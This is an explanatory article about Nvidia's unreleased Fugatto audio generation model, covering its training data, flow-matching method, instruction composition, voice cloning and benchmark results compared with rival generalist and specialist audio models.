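# Fugatto, Nvidia's 2024 audio model, and the decision not to release it

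## What Fugatto is and what Nvidia showed

Fugatto is a generative AI model for sound, developed at the chip company Nvidia. It produces speech, singing, music and sound effects from written prompts, and can also change existing recordings. The name stands for Foundational Generative Audio Transformer Opus 1. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most large language models. The full version of Fugatto has 2.5 billion weights, the numbers a model learns in training and that others need in order to run it.

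Nvidia presented Fugatto on 25 November 2024 with a blog post and a web page of samples, but did not release the model. The company had no immediate plans to release it because people might misuse it, according to Reuters' *Nvidia shows AI model that can modify voices, generate novel sounds*.

Nvidia announced Fugatto while the technical paper was still under review. Its researchers had submitted the paper anonymously in autumn 2024 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. The final version, *Fugatto 1* (Valle, Badlani and colleagues, 2025), cites web pages consulted on 21 and 23 September 2024, which roughly dates the writing. Nvidia's publication record gives 25 April 2025 as the publication date. The submitted and final versions differ in places.

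The paper has sixteen authors, and the work took more than a year. The first author, Rafael Valle, manages applied audio research at Nvidia and is also an orchestral conductor and composer. According to Kerris in *Now Hear This*, the blog post that announced the model, Rohan Badlani designed the controls that let a user combine several instructions and set the weight of each. The last author, Bryan Catanzaro, is Nvidia's vice president of applied deep learning research and explained to Reuters why the company was holding the model back.

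### Spectrograms, voices and cloning

A computer stores sound as a waveform, a list of air pressure measurements. At Fugatto's rate of 22 kHz, one second of audio takes about 22,000 of them. Fugatto first generates a mel-spectrogram, a picture of sound that shows how much energy each pitch band holds at each moment. It uses 80 bands, spaced closer together at low pitches and further apart at high ones, roughly as human hearing separates them. A second model, called a vocoder, then turns the spectrogram into a waveform. The team used BigVGAN V2, a vocoder that Nvidia had already put online.

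Fugatto's 22 kHz sampling rate limits its audio to frequencies below about 11 kHz, around half the range of a compact disc. Valle and colleagues plan to replace the mel-spectrogram with a representation that handles low frequencies and stereo better.

Much of the concern about audio models involves voices, and three of the terms used to discuss it overlap. Text-to-speech turns a transcript into spoken words. Many recent systems also accept a short recording of somebody talking and read the transcript in that person's voice. Voice conversion takes existing speech and changes the speaker's voice while keeping the words. Voice cloning is the broader term for producing new speech in a particular person's voice from a recording of that person, and either method can do it.

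The recording can be short. In *UniAudio*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2023) define both text-to-speech and voice conversion with a three-second speaker sample. Vyas, Shi and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Audiobox*, a paper from Meta, that speech models could already mimic any vocal style from a sample of that length. Fugatto can also clone voices, though it was not the first model to do so. The task list includes a prompt to say "May the force!" in the voice of an attached recording, and the team tested voice cloning on speakers who were absent from the training data. Nvidia presented cloning as a selling point, and Kerris suggests an online language course spoken in the voice of a relative or friend.

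### Generalists and specialists

Until recently, most audio models were specialists, each built for one task. A generalist audio model is trained on many tasks. Valle and colleagues argue that specialists perform very well at the task they were built for but often struggle when the data or the task changes. Generalists need no separate design for each task, can learn from very mixed data, and improve as developers add data and computing power. The researchers draw this argument from language models, which displaced many single-purpose text systems in this way.

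Specialist audio models did have gaps. Vyas and colleagues describe sound-effect models that produced only speech-like mumbling when a user asked for a person speaking, because the user had no way to supply a transcript. The large speech models of the time were weak at other sounds because their developers had trained them mostly on audiobooks, which contain little coughing, screaming or stadium noise.

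However, training one model on all kinds of audio can make its speech worse, because speech needs each consonant at the right instant, while a recording of rain has no such structure. Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into this conflict in *UniSonate* and dealt with it by training on speech first, then adding music, then sound effects. They report that the extra material improved the speech when added in that order. Yang and colleagues had also found that their tasks helped one another. A general model can evidently benefit from varied training data, but the benefit depends on how its developers mix and order the data. Fugatto's team claimed that it was competitive with specialist models overall and occasionally beat them at making sound effects and music from text, though it was behind them on some other tasks.

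### The models that came before

Fugatto's two most relevant predecessors appeared in late 2023. UniAudio, from researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Carnegie Mellon, Microsoft and Zhejiang University, handles eleven tasks across speech, singing, music and sound effects. It converts all audio into discrete codes and predicts the next code in the sequence, much as a language model predicts the next piece of text. The team trained it on seven of the tasks, added the other four through further training, and released the code.

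Meta's Audiobox generated speech and sound effects. A user could describe a voice in words, supply a sample of one, or do both, for instance to keep a recorded voice but change the emotion or the surroundings. Audiobox and Fugatto both use flow matching, a training method in which a model learns the direction from random noise to real data.

The Fugatto team used a table of seven properties to show what they thought these models lacked. Only Fugatto has a tick in every row. Audiobox has ticks for large-scale data and for accepting more than one kind of input, but crosses for the number of tasks, free-form instructions, open-ended generation and compositionality (the ability to combine instructions). UniAudio has only one cross, for compositionality, and a question mark for free-form instructions.

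The authors assigned these marks themselves and do not define the table's rows. Some of the marks are debatable. For example, Audiobox accepts ordinary English, and one of its example prompts reads "A young woman speaks with a high pitch and fast pace." Presumably the authors gave it a cross because such a sentence describes a voice but does not tell the model which task to perform.

The row for large-scale data also changed during review. Audiobox and UniAudio both had crosses in the anonymous version of *Fugatto 1*, and both have ticks in the published version. The correction was warranted because Yang and colleagues trained UniAudio on 165,000 hours of audio, more than three times the 50,000 hours that the published Fugatto paper gives as the minimum size of its dataset.

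The table also gives little support to a claim in Nvidia's publicity, where Kerris calls Fugatto "the first foundational generative AI model that showcases emergent properties". In the paper, an emergent ability is one that larger versions of a model show and smaller ones lack. All five rival models have question marks in the table's row for emergent abilities, because the authors did not know whether those models had them.

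The complaint about instructions has some outside support. Qiang and colleagues, who work at Tianjin University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the video company Kuaishou, also criticise UniAudio and Audiobox, for inconsistent input formats or a reliance on extra training for particular tasks. But they were promoting their own model, UniSonate. Their comparison table lists only UniSonate as covering speech, music and sound effects together, and it omits UniAudio, Audiobox and Fugatto.

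Nvidia's later work in this area was closer to UniAudio's design. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes Audex, a language model that treats sound as extra vocabulary and predicts it piece by piece. Six of the paper's authors, including Catanzaro, had worked on Fugatto. Nvidia released Audex's weights.

### What users could ask for

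The paper's appendix lists about twenty kinds of task, each with a short prompt. They fall roughly into three groups, though a few could fit in more than one.

Fugatto's most familiar task is making sound from text. The paper's example for sound effects is "Generate a saxophone barking", and there are similar prompts for music and speech. A user can specify the words of a speech or song and describe the voice by sex, language or accent.

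The team says Fugatto can also alter a recording that the user supplies. For example, a user can write "Make this calm sample sound angry" and insert the recording after the word "sample". Other tasks in this group include changing a speaker's accent, raising the pitch, slowing the delivery, adding reverb, putting drums behind a guitar track, and voice conversion. The paper has benchmark results for only some of these tasks. It has them for changing emotion, for example, but not for changing accent or for voice conversion.

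Fugatto can also separate and repair audio, which is closer to a sound engineer's routine work. A user can ask it to pull one instrument out of a mix with a prompt such as "Give me the piano from this music track." The model can remove effects from a recording, clean up noisy speech, fill in a missing stretch, or restore high frequencies lost in a low-quality copy.

Specialist software already existed for most of these jobs, but Nvidia was offering one model that could do all of them from plain requests. Reuters wrote that Fugatto's ability to take in and modify existing audio set it apart from other AI technologies. This gave Fugatto too much credit, since UniAudio could already convert voices and edit both speech and sound effects.

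### The samples

Most of what the public heard came from Nvidia's sample page, also titled *Fugatto 1*. Its best-known clips are of sounds that hardly exist elsewhere. In one, a saxophone barks and then meows, though according to the page's notes this may have happened before in free jazz. In others, a typewriter whispers each letter as it is typed, and a choir of sirens holds long, calm chords. Another has dogs barking in time to electronic dance music, although the prompt only listed the music, the dogs and some cats. Valle told Kerris that a demonstration of this kind made the team burst out laughing.

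The operatic samples are musically more ambitious. They start from a melody in MIDI, a format that stores which notes to play and when. Fugatto receives a plain audio rendering of the melody with the prompt "Turn this MIDI melody into a female voice, operatic singing style", in one case with lyrics. Reuters described the same ability as turning a line played on a piano into one sung by a human voice. The researchers say they never trained Fugatto to do this. They had trained it to turn MIDI arrangements, with eight instrumental parts on average, into natural-sounding music, and separately to sing from a written description. They tentatively suggest that the model interpolates between the two tasks.

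In a related set of clips, Fugatto turns a recording of a person talking into singing, again without training on that task. These may be the most revealing samples on the page for anyone worried about voice cloning, because they suggest that an ordinary speech recording is enough to generate a song.

Other clips demonstrate Badlani's controls. In one series, the user changes the weights on the birds and the dogs to make one more prominent than the other. In another, the sound of a rainy night changes to birdsong at dawn.

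Nvidia picked all of these clips. The page includes no failures and does not give the number of attempts behind each success. Someone made its two longest showpieces, a rap song and an introduction for a film, by generating the parts with Fugatto and assembling them in a digital audio workstation, the standard software for editing and mixing. The one outside musician in Nvidia's announcement, the producer Ido Zmishlany, called the model "wild", but he is also a co-founder of a company in Nvidia's start-up programme.

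The public could not check any of this with their own prompts. Tom's Guide's *Meet Fugatto* told readers that the model was not available to try, and it existed for them only as a research paper. Listeners could judge whether the saxophone really barked, but only Nvidia could say how many attempts had failed or how well the model would copy a voice that Nvidia had not chosen.

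## How Fugatto was trained to follow instructions about sound

A language model can learn many tasks from ordinary text because people often write a request next to the response. A web page might have an English sentence, the words "in French" and then the translation, and a model trained to predict the next word on enough such pages learns to translate. Audio recordings rarely include the request. When an actor reads a line angrily, for example, the recording does not include the director asking for anger. Valle and colleagues therefore had to supply the instructions themselves, and Kerris says building the dataset was one of the hardest parts of the project.

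RAVDESS, a public collection of emotional speech, illustrates how Fugatto was trained. It has recordings of the same speaker saying the same sentence in different emotions. A model can learn to turn anger into fear from an angry recording and a fearful one, but only if someone adds an instruction that connects the two.

### Writing the instructions

The researchers had a language model write short Python programs that assemble requests from lists of interchangeable phrases, instead of having it write millions of requests one by one. Each program covers a particular task and can produce requests in four styles, which the team called standard, young crowd, thirty-somethings and professional. In the paper's example, a program for reversing a sound, one of the eight sentence patterns combines four openings, three verbs, five nouns and three endings in the standard style to make 180 sentences,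 such as "Can you reverse the clip I attached." The team could then give the language model a finished program and ask for another that covered a harder task. They preferred Claude Sonnet to GPT-4o for this work after an informal comparison.

For the two RAVDESS recordings, a program of this kind turns the labels "angry" and "fearful" into a request. One of the paper's samples reads "I want to switch from angry to fearful."

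Some of the generated instructions are clumsy. Another pattern in the reversing program produces "We need the clip I sent to be reversing", and a sample request for speech begins "Stitch up a spiel in en declaring". Real users write clumsily too, so this may not have done much harm. But Valle and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet established how much the free-form instructions contributed to Fugatto's emergent abilities.

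The team also wanted both absolute and relative instructions. An absolute instruction describes the sound the user wants, as in "synthesize a happy voice", while a relative one describes a change to an existing sound, as in "increase the happiness of this voice". An absolute instruction to speak the sentence fearfully needs only the fearful recording, but a relative instruction also needs the angry one. For qualities that come in degrees, the programs match the wording to the size of the change, from "add a touch more resonance" to "dramatically enhance the resonance".

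Many recordings had no useful description for the programs to work with. The team used Audio Flamingo, an Nvidia model that takes in audio and responds in text, to caption general sounds. They then filtered out poor captions using CLAP scores, which measure how well a sound matches a text description. These scores are estimates made by a separate model.

For speech, the team instead used models to estimate attributes such as the speaker's sex, the emotion and the quality of the recording, then turned these labels into a description of the voice using templates from a language model. When a dataset included information about the speakers, the team added that too, with mixed results. One sample request, for a voice "like a middle-aged who is not Hispanic", gives very little idea of how the voice should sound.

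### New tasks from old recordings

The researchers built the emotion task by rearranging existing data. They looked for collections in which one thing stays the same while others vary. They grouped emotional recordings by speaker and transcript, then paired the recordings within each group. Two recordings with different emotions became an example of changing the emotion. If the emotion was the same but one recording expressed it more strongly, the pair became a request to intensify it. If the strength matched too, the pair became a request for another take. An actor who has recorded a sentence in five emotions can supply 20 examples of changing emotion, because each of the ten pairs works in both directions.

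The team used other collections in a similar way. One has the same musical note played on different instruments, which gives examples of swapping instruments. Another stores each part of a song as a separate track, so the team could create requests to extract, remove or add a part. For these requests, they used only real mixtures, not combinations of unrelated tracks.

The team also built paired examples for voice conversion from VCTK, a collection of English speech by many speakers. For text-to-speech, they gave the model the speaker's previous sentence where possible, and otherwise another sample. The team therefore trained Fugatto directly to copy voices, but not to turn speech into song, which it can also do.

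Where no suitable pairs existed, the team made them with audio software. Pedalboard, Spotify's library of audio effects, can add reverb to a plain speech recording. The pair is an example of adding reverb if the plain version is the input, and of removing it if the order is reversed. Two versions with different amounts of reverb illustrate a relative instruction, such as "reduce the room size for the reverb moderately". The method only works if the original recording is free of effects, which the researchers thought safer to assume for speech than for music.

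Nvidia's researchers used Praat, a program for analysing speech, to change a speaker's pitch, speaking rate and formants, the resonances that help give a voice its character. They limited the changes because larger ones introduced audible flaws. Praat could make an angry actor sound higher or faster but not afraid, so the emotion task still depended on recordings of people expressing both anger and fear.

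### The size and sources of the dataset

The finished dataset had at least 20 million rows, each pairing text with audio. Valle and colleagues estimated that it held at least 50,000 hours of audio by assuming ten seconds per row, which works out to about 55,600 hours. The amount of distinct audio is uncertain, partly because the same recording can appear in several rows. The RAVDESS dataset, for example, supplied material for changing emotion, changing intensity, creating variations and describing voices.

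The anonymous version of the paper used the same number of rows and the same ten-second assumption but gave a total of 2.9 million hours, or about 330 years, which was more than fifty times too high. *YODAS v3* (2026) puts the combined total of nearly all open speech collections in late 2024 at little more than one million hours, and the largest private collections at over 10 million hours.

The paper gives a sampling weight for each dataset, which determines how often training uses that dataset. The table below sums the weights of entries that share a source.

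| Source | Content | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|
| LibriVox, English | Audiobooks read by volunteers | 52.5 |
| Million Song Dataset | Music, mostly with machine-written captions | 41.4 |
| AudioSet | Everyday sounds and music, with captions from Audio Flamingo | 37.2 |
| SoundVE-Caps | Captioned sounds | 37.0 |
| YODAS, English subset "+ additions" | Speech from YouTube | 27.2 |
| DNS Challenge 2020 | Speech and background noise | 14.2 |
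| ESD and RAVDESS emotion pairs | One speaker and sentence, two emotions | 2.1 |

The top five sources make up about 60 percent of the total weight, and the emotion pairs make up less than 1 percent. The LibriVox and CML audiobook collections in seven European languages other than English have a combined weight of only 6.2. Kerris credits the team's international make-up with strengthening Fugatto's multilingual abilities, but the training data was overwhelmingly English.

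MTG-Jamendo, one of the smaller music sources, has a weight of 2.2. The music platform Jamendo is suing Nvidia over the dataset, according to PayAuthors' *Jamendo refiles its copyright suit against NVIDIA* (2026).

The origin of the YouTube speech is less clear than the table suggests. In the anonymous version, Valle and colleagues called this entry "NVYT-English" and stressed that the whole compilation was "exclusively comprised of open source data". The published version uses the YODAS name instead, with the same weight and mix of tasks, and drops the word "exclusively". *YODAS* (Li, Takamichi and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset of more than 500,000 hours of YouTube speech in over 100 languages, distributed under a Creative Commons licence. But the Fugatto team did not explain what they added or how much.

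### From a request to a sound

Suppose a user supplies an angry recording and writes "I want to switch from angry to fearful." Fugatto processes the text and the recording separately at first. The text goes to ByT5, an existing language model that reads individual bytes instead of whole words, so it can handle unusual characters, including the phonetic symbols that the team converted text into before training. The team froze ByT5, leaving its weights unchanged while they trained the rest of the system.

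A small three-layer network processes the recording as an 80-band mel-spectrogram. Fugatto then converts the text and the audio into equal-length lists of numbers and joins these lists into one sequence.

The main network is a transformer. It has 24 layers in the 2.5-billion-weight version, the largest of the three the team compared. It starts from a spectrogram of random noise. At each layer it can draw on any part of the joined sequence, such as the word "fearful" or a syllable in the angry recording. It outputs a vector field, which gives the direction and speed at which each value in the noisy spectrogram should change.

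Heun's solver, a standard numerical method, follows the vector field from noise to sound in small steps. At each step it calculates the direction at the current point, makes a trial move, calculates the direction at the new point, and then moves from the original point along the average of the two. The paper reports "50 function evaluations, 100 in practice", presumably because each step needs two calculations. The result is a new spectrogram, ideally of the same person saying the same sentence in fear, and the BigVGAN vocoder turns it into a waveform.

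### Learning the direction from noise to sound

The network learns its vector field through flow matching. Take one value from the spectrogram of the fearful recording, which is the answer the model should produce, and call it x₁. Then draw a random value, x₀, and choose a time t between 0 and 1. At t = 0 there is only noise, and at t = 1 the sound is almost complete. The training program mixes the two values according to this rule:

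xₜ = (1 − (1 − s)t)x₀ + t x₁

Here s is a small constant, which the Fugatto team set at 0.01. The network's task is to predict the target:

x₁ − (1 − s)x₀

If x₀ is −1, x₁ is 2 and t is 0.5, the noise has a weight of 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. The mixture is therefore −0.505 + 1 = 0.495, and the target is 2 + 0.99 = 2.99. This target is the speed at which the mixture changes as t increases. A value that starts at −1 and moves at 2.99 for one unit of time ends at 1.99, just short of the true value of 2, because s leaves 1 percent of the noise in place.

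During training the network receives the mixture, the time, the instruction and the angry recording, but not x₀ or x₁ separately. If it predicts 2.5 in this example, its error is 0.49, and the training program squares this to get 0.24. The program averages the squared errors across the spectrogram and adjusts the weights to reduce them. The same noisy mixture could lead to many different recordings, so the network can predict the direction better if it uses the instruction and the angry recording.

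The same mixing rule appears in *Alignment-Free Text-Audiobox for Voice Dubbing and Full-Duplex Dialogue Synthesis* (2026), but with a much smaller s, 0.00001.

### Two phases of training

The researchers first trained Fugatto on a subset of tasks using template instructions. These name the task and then list details such as the language or emotion in a fixed order, with markers around each one. This phase lasted about a million steps. The researchers moved on once validation scores and their own listening persuaded them that the model could follow the templates.

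The second phase lasted about 250,000 steps and covered all the tasks. Half of the instructions were now free-form sentences from the Python programs. The team lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, from 0.0001 to 0.000001. Kerris reports that Fugatto learned to sing from text prompts through fine-tuning on small amounts of singing data, so singing may have been added late.

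Valle and colleagues describe training in stages as convenient but "not strictly necessary". Other developers have used stages to keep tasks from interfering with one another. *Unified Audio Generation and Editing via Joint Condition Modeling and Progressive Training* (2026) gives this as a benefit of the training strategy for AudioWeave, a later model that generates and edits audio.

To give small datasets some influence on training, the team initially sampled with an upsampling parameter of 0.25. In the usual form of this method, the chance of drawing from a dataset is proportional to its size raised to that power, so a dataset 10,000 times larger than another is drawn only ten times as often. The researchers then adjusted the weights by hand according to validation scores, and they call balancing many benchmarks "herculean". They published one weight per dataset but no history of the changes,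 which would make the training hard to repeat exactly.

Nvidia's accounts of the hardware also differ. Both versions of the paper list at least 32 A100 chips, while Kerris's announcement lists 32 of the newer, faster H100s. The paper mentions the A100s when describing the first phase, so the team may have changed chips later, but neither source explains the difference. Since the paper also omits the training time and the number of examples per step, outsiders cannot reliably estimate how much computing power was used to train Fugatto.

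### The timing choice that ruined speech

The flow-matching rule does not specify how often training should use each value of t. Traditionally, t is sampled uniformly, so every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Stable Audio's public code favoured values near 0.5, while other researchers recommended more values near zero, where the mixture is mostly noise. The Fugatto team tested the Stable Audio approach against uniform sampling.

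The Stable Audio formula places about 73 percent of the values between 0.25 and 0.75, compared with 50 percent under uniform sampling. It places only 1.4 percent below 0.1, compared with 10 percent under uniform sampling. Using the formula made Fugatto slightly better at generating sounds from text, but the model could no longer follow a transcript properly when generating speech. The team therefore kept uniform sampling, which worked for all the tasks.

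Valle and colleagues believe that the model got stuck in a poor solution, reducing its errors without using the text. They had seen similar failures in earlier speech systems. One plausible reason is that a half-finished spectrogram already shows much of what comes next, whereas when the spectrogram is still almost pure noise, the transcript is the main clue to which words belong where. The paper does not test this explanation or give word error rates for the comparison.

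Work on other models suggests the problem depends on the system. For sound effects and music, *ETTA* (2024) also favours middle values and cites earlier findings that they give better results. According to *WavTTS* (2026), flow-matching speech models typically use uniform sampling, but WavTTS itself concentrates on the noisier end. *BareWave* (2026) describes a speech model that starts with a distribution from the same family as Stable Audio's and later switches to uniform sampling. Text-Audiobox, which also generates speech, uses a distribution from that family too, so non-uniform sampling does not always stop a model from learning to speak.

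## How Fugatto combines instructions, and how well it performed

At each step of generation, Fugatto predicts the direction that leads from noise to the requested sound. A prompt on its own often changes this direction too little, and the result fits the request only loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect. The model makes one prediction with the prompt (v) and another without it (v_empty), and the program then moves the result further along the difference between them:

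guided prediction = v + g(v − v_empty)

The number g sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose that for one value in the spectrogram, the model predicts 0.2 with no prompt and 1.0 when prompted for a barking dog, a difference of 0.8. If g is 2, guidance adds twice that difference to 1.0, giving 2.6.

The model therefore has to learn to work without a prompt as well. To teach this, developers usually blank out the prompt in some training examples. Kong and colleagues did so for 10 percent of the speech and sound examples they used to train Audex.

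### Adding, subtracting and timing sounds

ComposableART (Composable Audio Representation Transformation) extends guidance to several instructions. The program applies guidance to each instruction separately, multiplies each result by a weight that the user chooses, and adds them up:

combined prediction = sum of wₖ × [vₖ + g(vₖ − v_empty)]

Here k indexes the instructions. Suppose the user also wants a bird, for which the model predicts −0.5, and gives the dog a weight of 0.7 and the bird a weight of 0.3. The calculation is then as follows.

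| Instruction | Prediction | After guidance (g = 2) | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 1.82 |
| Bird | −0.5 | −1.9 | 0.3 | −0.57 |
| Combined | | | | 1.25 |

The program does this for every value in the spectrogram at every generation step. The method needs no retraining, but each extra instruction requires an extra prediction.

A negative weight steers the sound away from an instruction. With weights of 1 for the dog and −1 for the bird, the combined prediction is 2.6 + 1.9 = 4.5, which is further from the bird than the dog prompt alone would produce.

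The weights can also change during the recording, because each frame, a short time slice of the spectrogram, can have its own. If the dog's weight falls from 0.7 to 0.3 while the bird's rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the same predictions give 1.25 at the start and −0.55 at the end. The change from a rainy night to birdsong on Nvidia's sample page works this way.

The predictions can also come from different models. The team trained one version of Fugatto on speech and another on general sounds, then added their predictions to produce speech with dogs barking or water flowing. Valle and colleagues suggest that developers could use this method to combine specialized models without training one very large model.

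Other researchers had already combined prompts in a similar way for images and audio. The Fugatto team claims novelty for extending the method to whole tasks, separate models and changes over time.

### The tests on pairs of sounds

The team tested ComposableART on all 45 possible pairs of ten kinds of sound, including a violin, wind, water, a truck horn and an aircraft. For each pair, they compared ComposableART with an ordinary written request such as "synthesize Event 1 and Event 2". They computed a CLAP score for each sound separately, on a scale from −1 to 1 where higher is better.

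As the weight on one sound increased, its CLAP score rose and the other sound's score fell. The written request doesn't offer this control, and each sound in its output was less distinct than in ComposableART's output at higher weights. However, the written request had fewer samples because the computation timed out.

The negation test, which had the clearest numbers, asked for one sound without another. The team either wrote "NOT" before the unwanted sound or gave it a weight of −1.

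| Method | Wanted sound | Unwanted sound |
|---|---|---|
| The word "NOT" | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| ComposableART | 0.06 | −0.04 |

When prompts used the word "NOT" to exclude a sound, the output matched the unwanted sound better than the wanted one. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports a similar problem in CLAP-style search models, which often respond to a request that excludes a sound by retrieving recordings of it. Fugatto processes its prompts with a different text model, but Valle and colleagues note that training examples of negation are rarely available.

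ComposableART removed the unwanted sound, but a score of 0.06 suggests that the wanted sound was barely recognisable. Fugatto's singing samples scored 0.45 to 0.49 against their captions, although those captions were longer and more detailed. The weights may partly explain the low score. Every prediction includes a component that removes the initial noise, whatever the prompt. Weights of 1 and −1 add to zero, so this shared component cancels out and some of the noise may remain. Weights of 2 and −1 would preserve it, but the paper reports no test of them. Valle and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of weights needs more analysis, and so does using the size of the combined prediction to make control more stable.

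To test control over timing, the researchers used ComposableART to fade one sound in and the other out, and compared the result with audio generated from the written request "Event 2 followed by Event 1". They measured CLAP scores in overlapping two-second windows. The scores rose and fell steadily with ComposableART, while the audio from the written request followed the intended order less well. In a separate speech test, the average pitch of the voice fell as the weight on "low pitch" increased.

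The team published only selected samples for combinations of tasks and models, without scores. They point out that no established measures exist for such unusual sounds.

### Copying a voice

The researchers tested Fugatto's speech by having it read sentences from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, in the voices of people who were not in its training data. They gave the model a sample of each voice, as in training. The test favoured Fugatto because audiobooks were also the largest source of its training speech.

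Word error rate is the number of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong, adds or leaves out, as a percentage of the words in the transcript. Fugatto's rate was 2.66 percent with g at 2 and 2.44 percent with g at 3. The recogniser also makes mistakes on real recordings, where the rate was 2.20 percent. Fugatto was therefore almost as intelligible as a human reader, though UniAudio did slightly better, at 2.00 percent.

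Speaker similarity measures how closely the generated voice matches the original, as judged by a separate model. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Fugatto scored between 0.60 and 0.62, slightly above Microsoft's earlier VALL-E at 0.58, but below two other earlier models, UniAudio at 0.71 and Audiobox at 0.73. Valle and colleagues call this competitive. The scores show that Fugatto could imitate a stranger's voice from a short sample.

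### Sound effects, music and repair

For sound effects and music, the main measure is Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), which compares a set of generated recordings with a set of real ones. A neural network first converts each recording into a list of numbers that describe its features. Lagrange, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sound Scene Synthesis at the DCASE 2024 Challenge*, give the formula as:

FAD = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2√(ΣᵣΣ_g))

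The first term is the squared distance between the average features of the real recordings (μᵣ) and the generated ones (μ_g). The second compares how the features vary within each set, using the covariance matrices Σᵣ and Σ_g. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FAD is better, and two sets with the same averages and covariances score zero.

The repair tests used other measures. PESQ estimates how good speech sounds to a listener, and higher scores are better. Log-spectral distance measures how far a restored spectrum is from the original, so lower scores are better. The team reported results at two guidance strengths for each task, and the table below gives Fugatto's better result.

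| Task | Measure | Fugatto | Best listed rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound effects (AudioCaps) | FAD, lower is better | 1.36 | 1.10 (Audiobox) |
| Music (MusicCaps) | FAD, lower is better | 1.43 | 1.99 (a version of Tango) |
| Removing noise from speech | PESQ, higher is better | 2.77 | 3.26 (CleanUNet 2) |
| Restoring frequencies above 4 kHz | Log-spectral distance, lower is better | 1.29 | 1.25 (AudioSR) |
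| Restoring frequencies above 8 kHz | Log-spectral distance, lower is better | 1.25 | 0.88 (NuWave) |

Fugatto performed best on music. At both guidance strengths, it beat every listed rival, including MusicGen, a specialist music model that scored 5.02. It also led on the paper's two other music measures: another Fréchet distance, and the inception score, which is higher for sounds that are recognisable and varied.

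In noise removal, Fugatto raised the recordings' PESQ score from 1.59 to 2.77, but it still scored well below CleanUNet 2, a specialist model also from Nvidia. Three of CleanUNet 2's four authors worked on Fugatto.

Valle and colleagues say that Fugatto is "strictly better" than existing generalist models at making sound from text. That claim depends partly on their counting Audiobox as a specialist, even though it generates both speech and sound effects. It also depends on the guidance strength, g. With g set to 2, Fugatto's FAD on AudioCaps rose to 2.21, which is worse than the 1.68 of NExT-GPT, a model that also handles images and video.

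Fugatto's training data included material from AudioCaps and MusicCaps, the collections used for these two tests. Developers routinely train on one part of a collection and test on another, but this helps a model produce sounds that resemble the test recordings, which improves its FAD score.

The team reported no formal listening tests, so it is uncertain how much better Fugatto's music sounded to people. Lagrange and colleagues found that FAD agreed closely with human ratings in a 2024 competition for sound effects, with correlations of 0.94 for how well the main sound fitted the prompt and 0.77 for audio quality. But they compared only five systems and call the evidence weak. In the same competition, which Fugatto did not take part in, expert listeners gave the best system 5.8 out of 10 and a human sound designer 8.8.

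### Emotion and singing

Fugatto did much worse when it had to change the emotion in a recording while keeping the voice and the words. Its word error rate was 22 to 24 percent, compared with 7.4 percent for real emotional speech, and its speaker similarity was only about 0.2. The paper gives no similarity score for a real actor speaking the same sentence in two emotions, so some of the drop in similarity may be unavoidable. But Valle and colleagues accept that both results need improvement.

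Fugatto did better at conveying the emotion itself. An automatic classifier included the intended emotion in its top two predictions for 59 to 62 percent of Fugatto's samples, and for 62 percent of real recordings of human actors. Fugatto matched the actors on this measure, but the classifier often misidentified the actors' emotions too.

For singing, the researchers combined 13 snippets of famous lyrics with 10 musical styles, from country to opera, and asked for an unaccompanied voice. Raising g from 2 to 4 cut the word error rate from 71.90 to 19.54 percent, while the CLAP score for matching the description fell from 0.49 to 0.45. Speech recognisers are less accurate on singing, and the paper gives no error rate for real singers. But the recogniser was presumably the same at both settings, so Fugatto must have caused most of the errors at the lower one.

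The best guidance strength varied widely between tasks. It was 4 for clear lyrics, 3 for clear speech, 1 for the lowest FAD and 0.1 for the highest reported PESQ score. A user would have had to find the right setting for each task.

The benchmarks are also a weak test of how well Fugatto understood ordinary requests, because the team used the fixed template instructions unless they stated otherwise. For the singing test, they instead used sentences from one of their instruction-writing programs.

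### The claim of emergent abilities

The researchers trained versions of Fugatto with 0.8, 1.4 and 2.5 billion weights on the same mixture of data. The larger models made smaller errors on examples held back from training, and they could train longer before overfitting, which means fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. The paper shows this with error curves for three benchmarks.

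The evidence for emergent abilities is much weaker. Valle and colleagues write that they "informally" observed that the smallest model was worse than the larger ones at producing sounds such as a barking saxophone. They report no scores, number of attempts or blind comparison. Even if they were right, a gradual improvement with size would be hard to tell from an ability that appears suddenly, especially with only three sizes to compare.

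The team also uses "emergent" for sounds that are absent from the training data, which is a different claim. On the sample page, a column headed "Emergence?" gives the reason each sound counts, for example that flutes do not bark or meow. These explanations show that a sound is unusual, but not that a smaller model would fail to make it. The team does not describe searching the training data for similar recordings, and some examples, such as a banjo playing in the rain, are not very exotic.

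The team reported a score for only one emergent task, turning a simple melody into natural-sounding audio. Fugatto had trained on arrangements with several parts, and the team tested it on 250 single-part melodies, each two bars long. Its average pitch error was 1.00 with g at 2, compared with 0.21 for the measuring method itself. The paper's plots suggest that the unit is a semitone, the distance between neighbouring piano keys. The team shifted the original melody and Fugatto's version to the same key before comparing them, so the test ignored errors of key. Fugatto could evidently follow a tune roughly without direct training. But the team published this score only for the main model, so it does not show that the ability depends on model size.

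### Generalist audio models in 2026

Fugatto's scores date from 2024, and newer generalist models have since outperformed specialists in some areas. Speech generated by UniSonate, a model from Qiang and colleagues, has a word error rate of 1.47 percent on a standard English test, lower than the rates for real recordings (2.14 percent) and for the specialist speech models they compared. When they trained the same model on speech alone, the rate was 2.24 percent. UniSonate also beat two specialist music models on automatic ratings of musical structure, but it trailed the best specialist in sound effects. Unlike Fugatto, it cannot copy a voice from a recording.

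Sound effects no longer necessarily require a specialist model either. *UNISON* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates speech and sound effects, copies voices and edits recordings, but does not make music. The model has at most 732 million trained weights, less than a third of Fugatto's total, but also relies on a separate language model with 7 billion. Its best FAD on AudioCaps was 1.56, slightly better than the 1.59 scored by GenAU-L, a leading specialist model, although GenAU-L's sounds matched their descriptions better.

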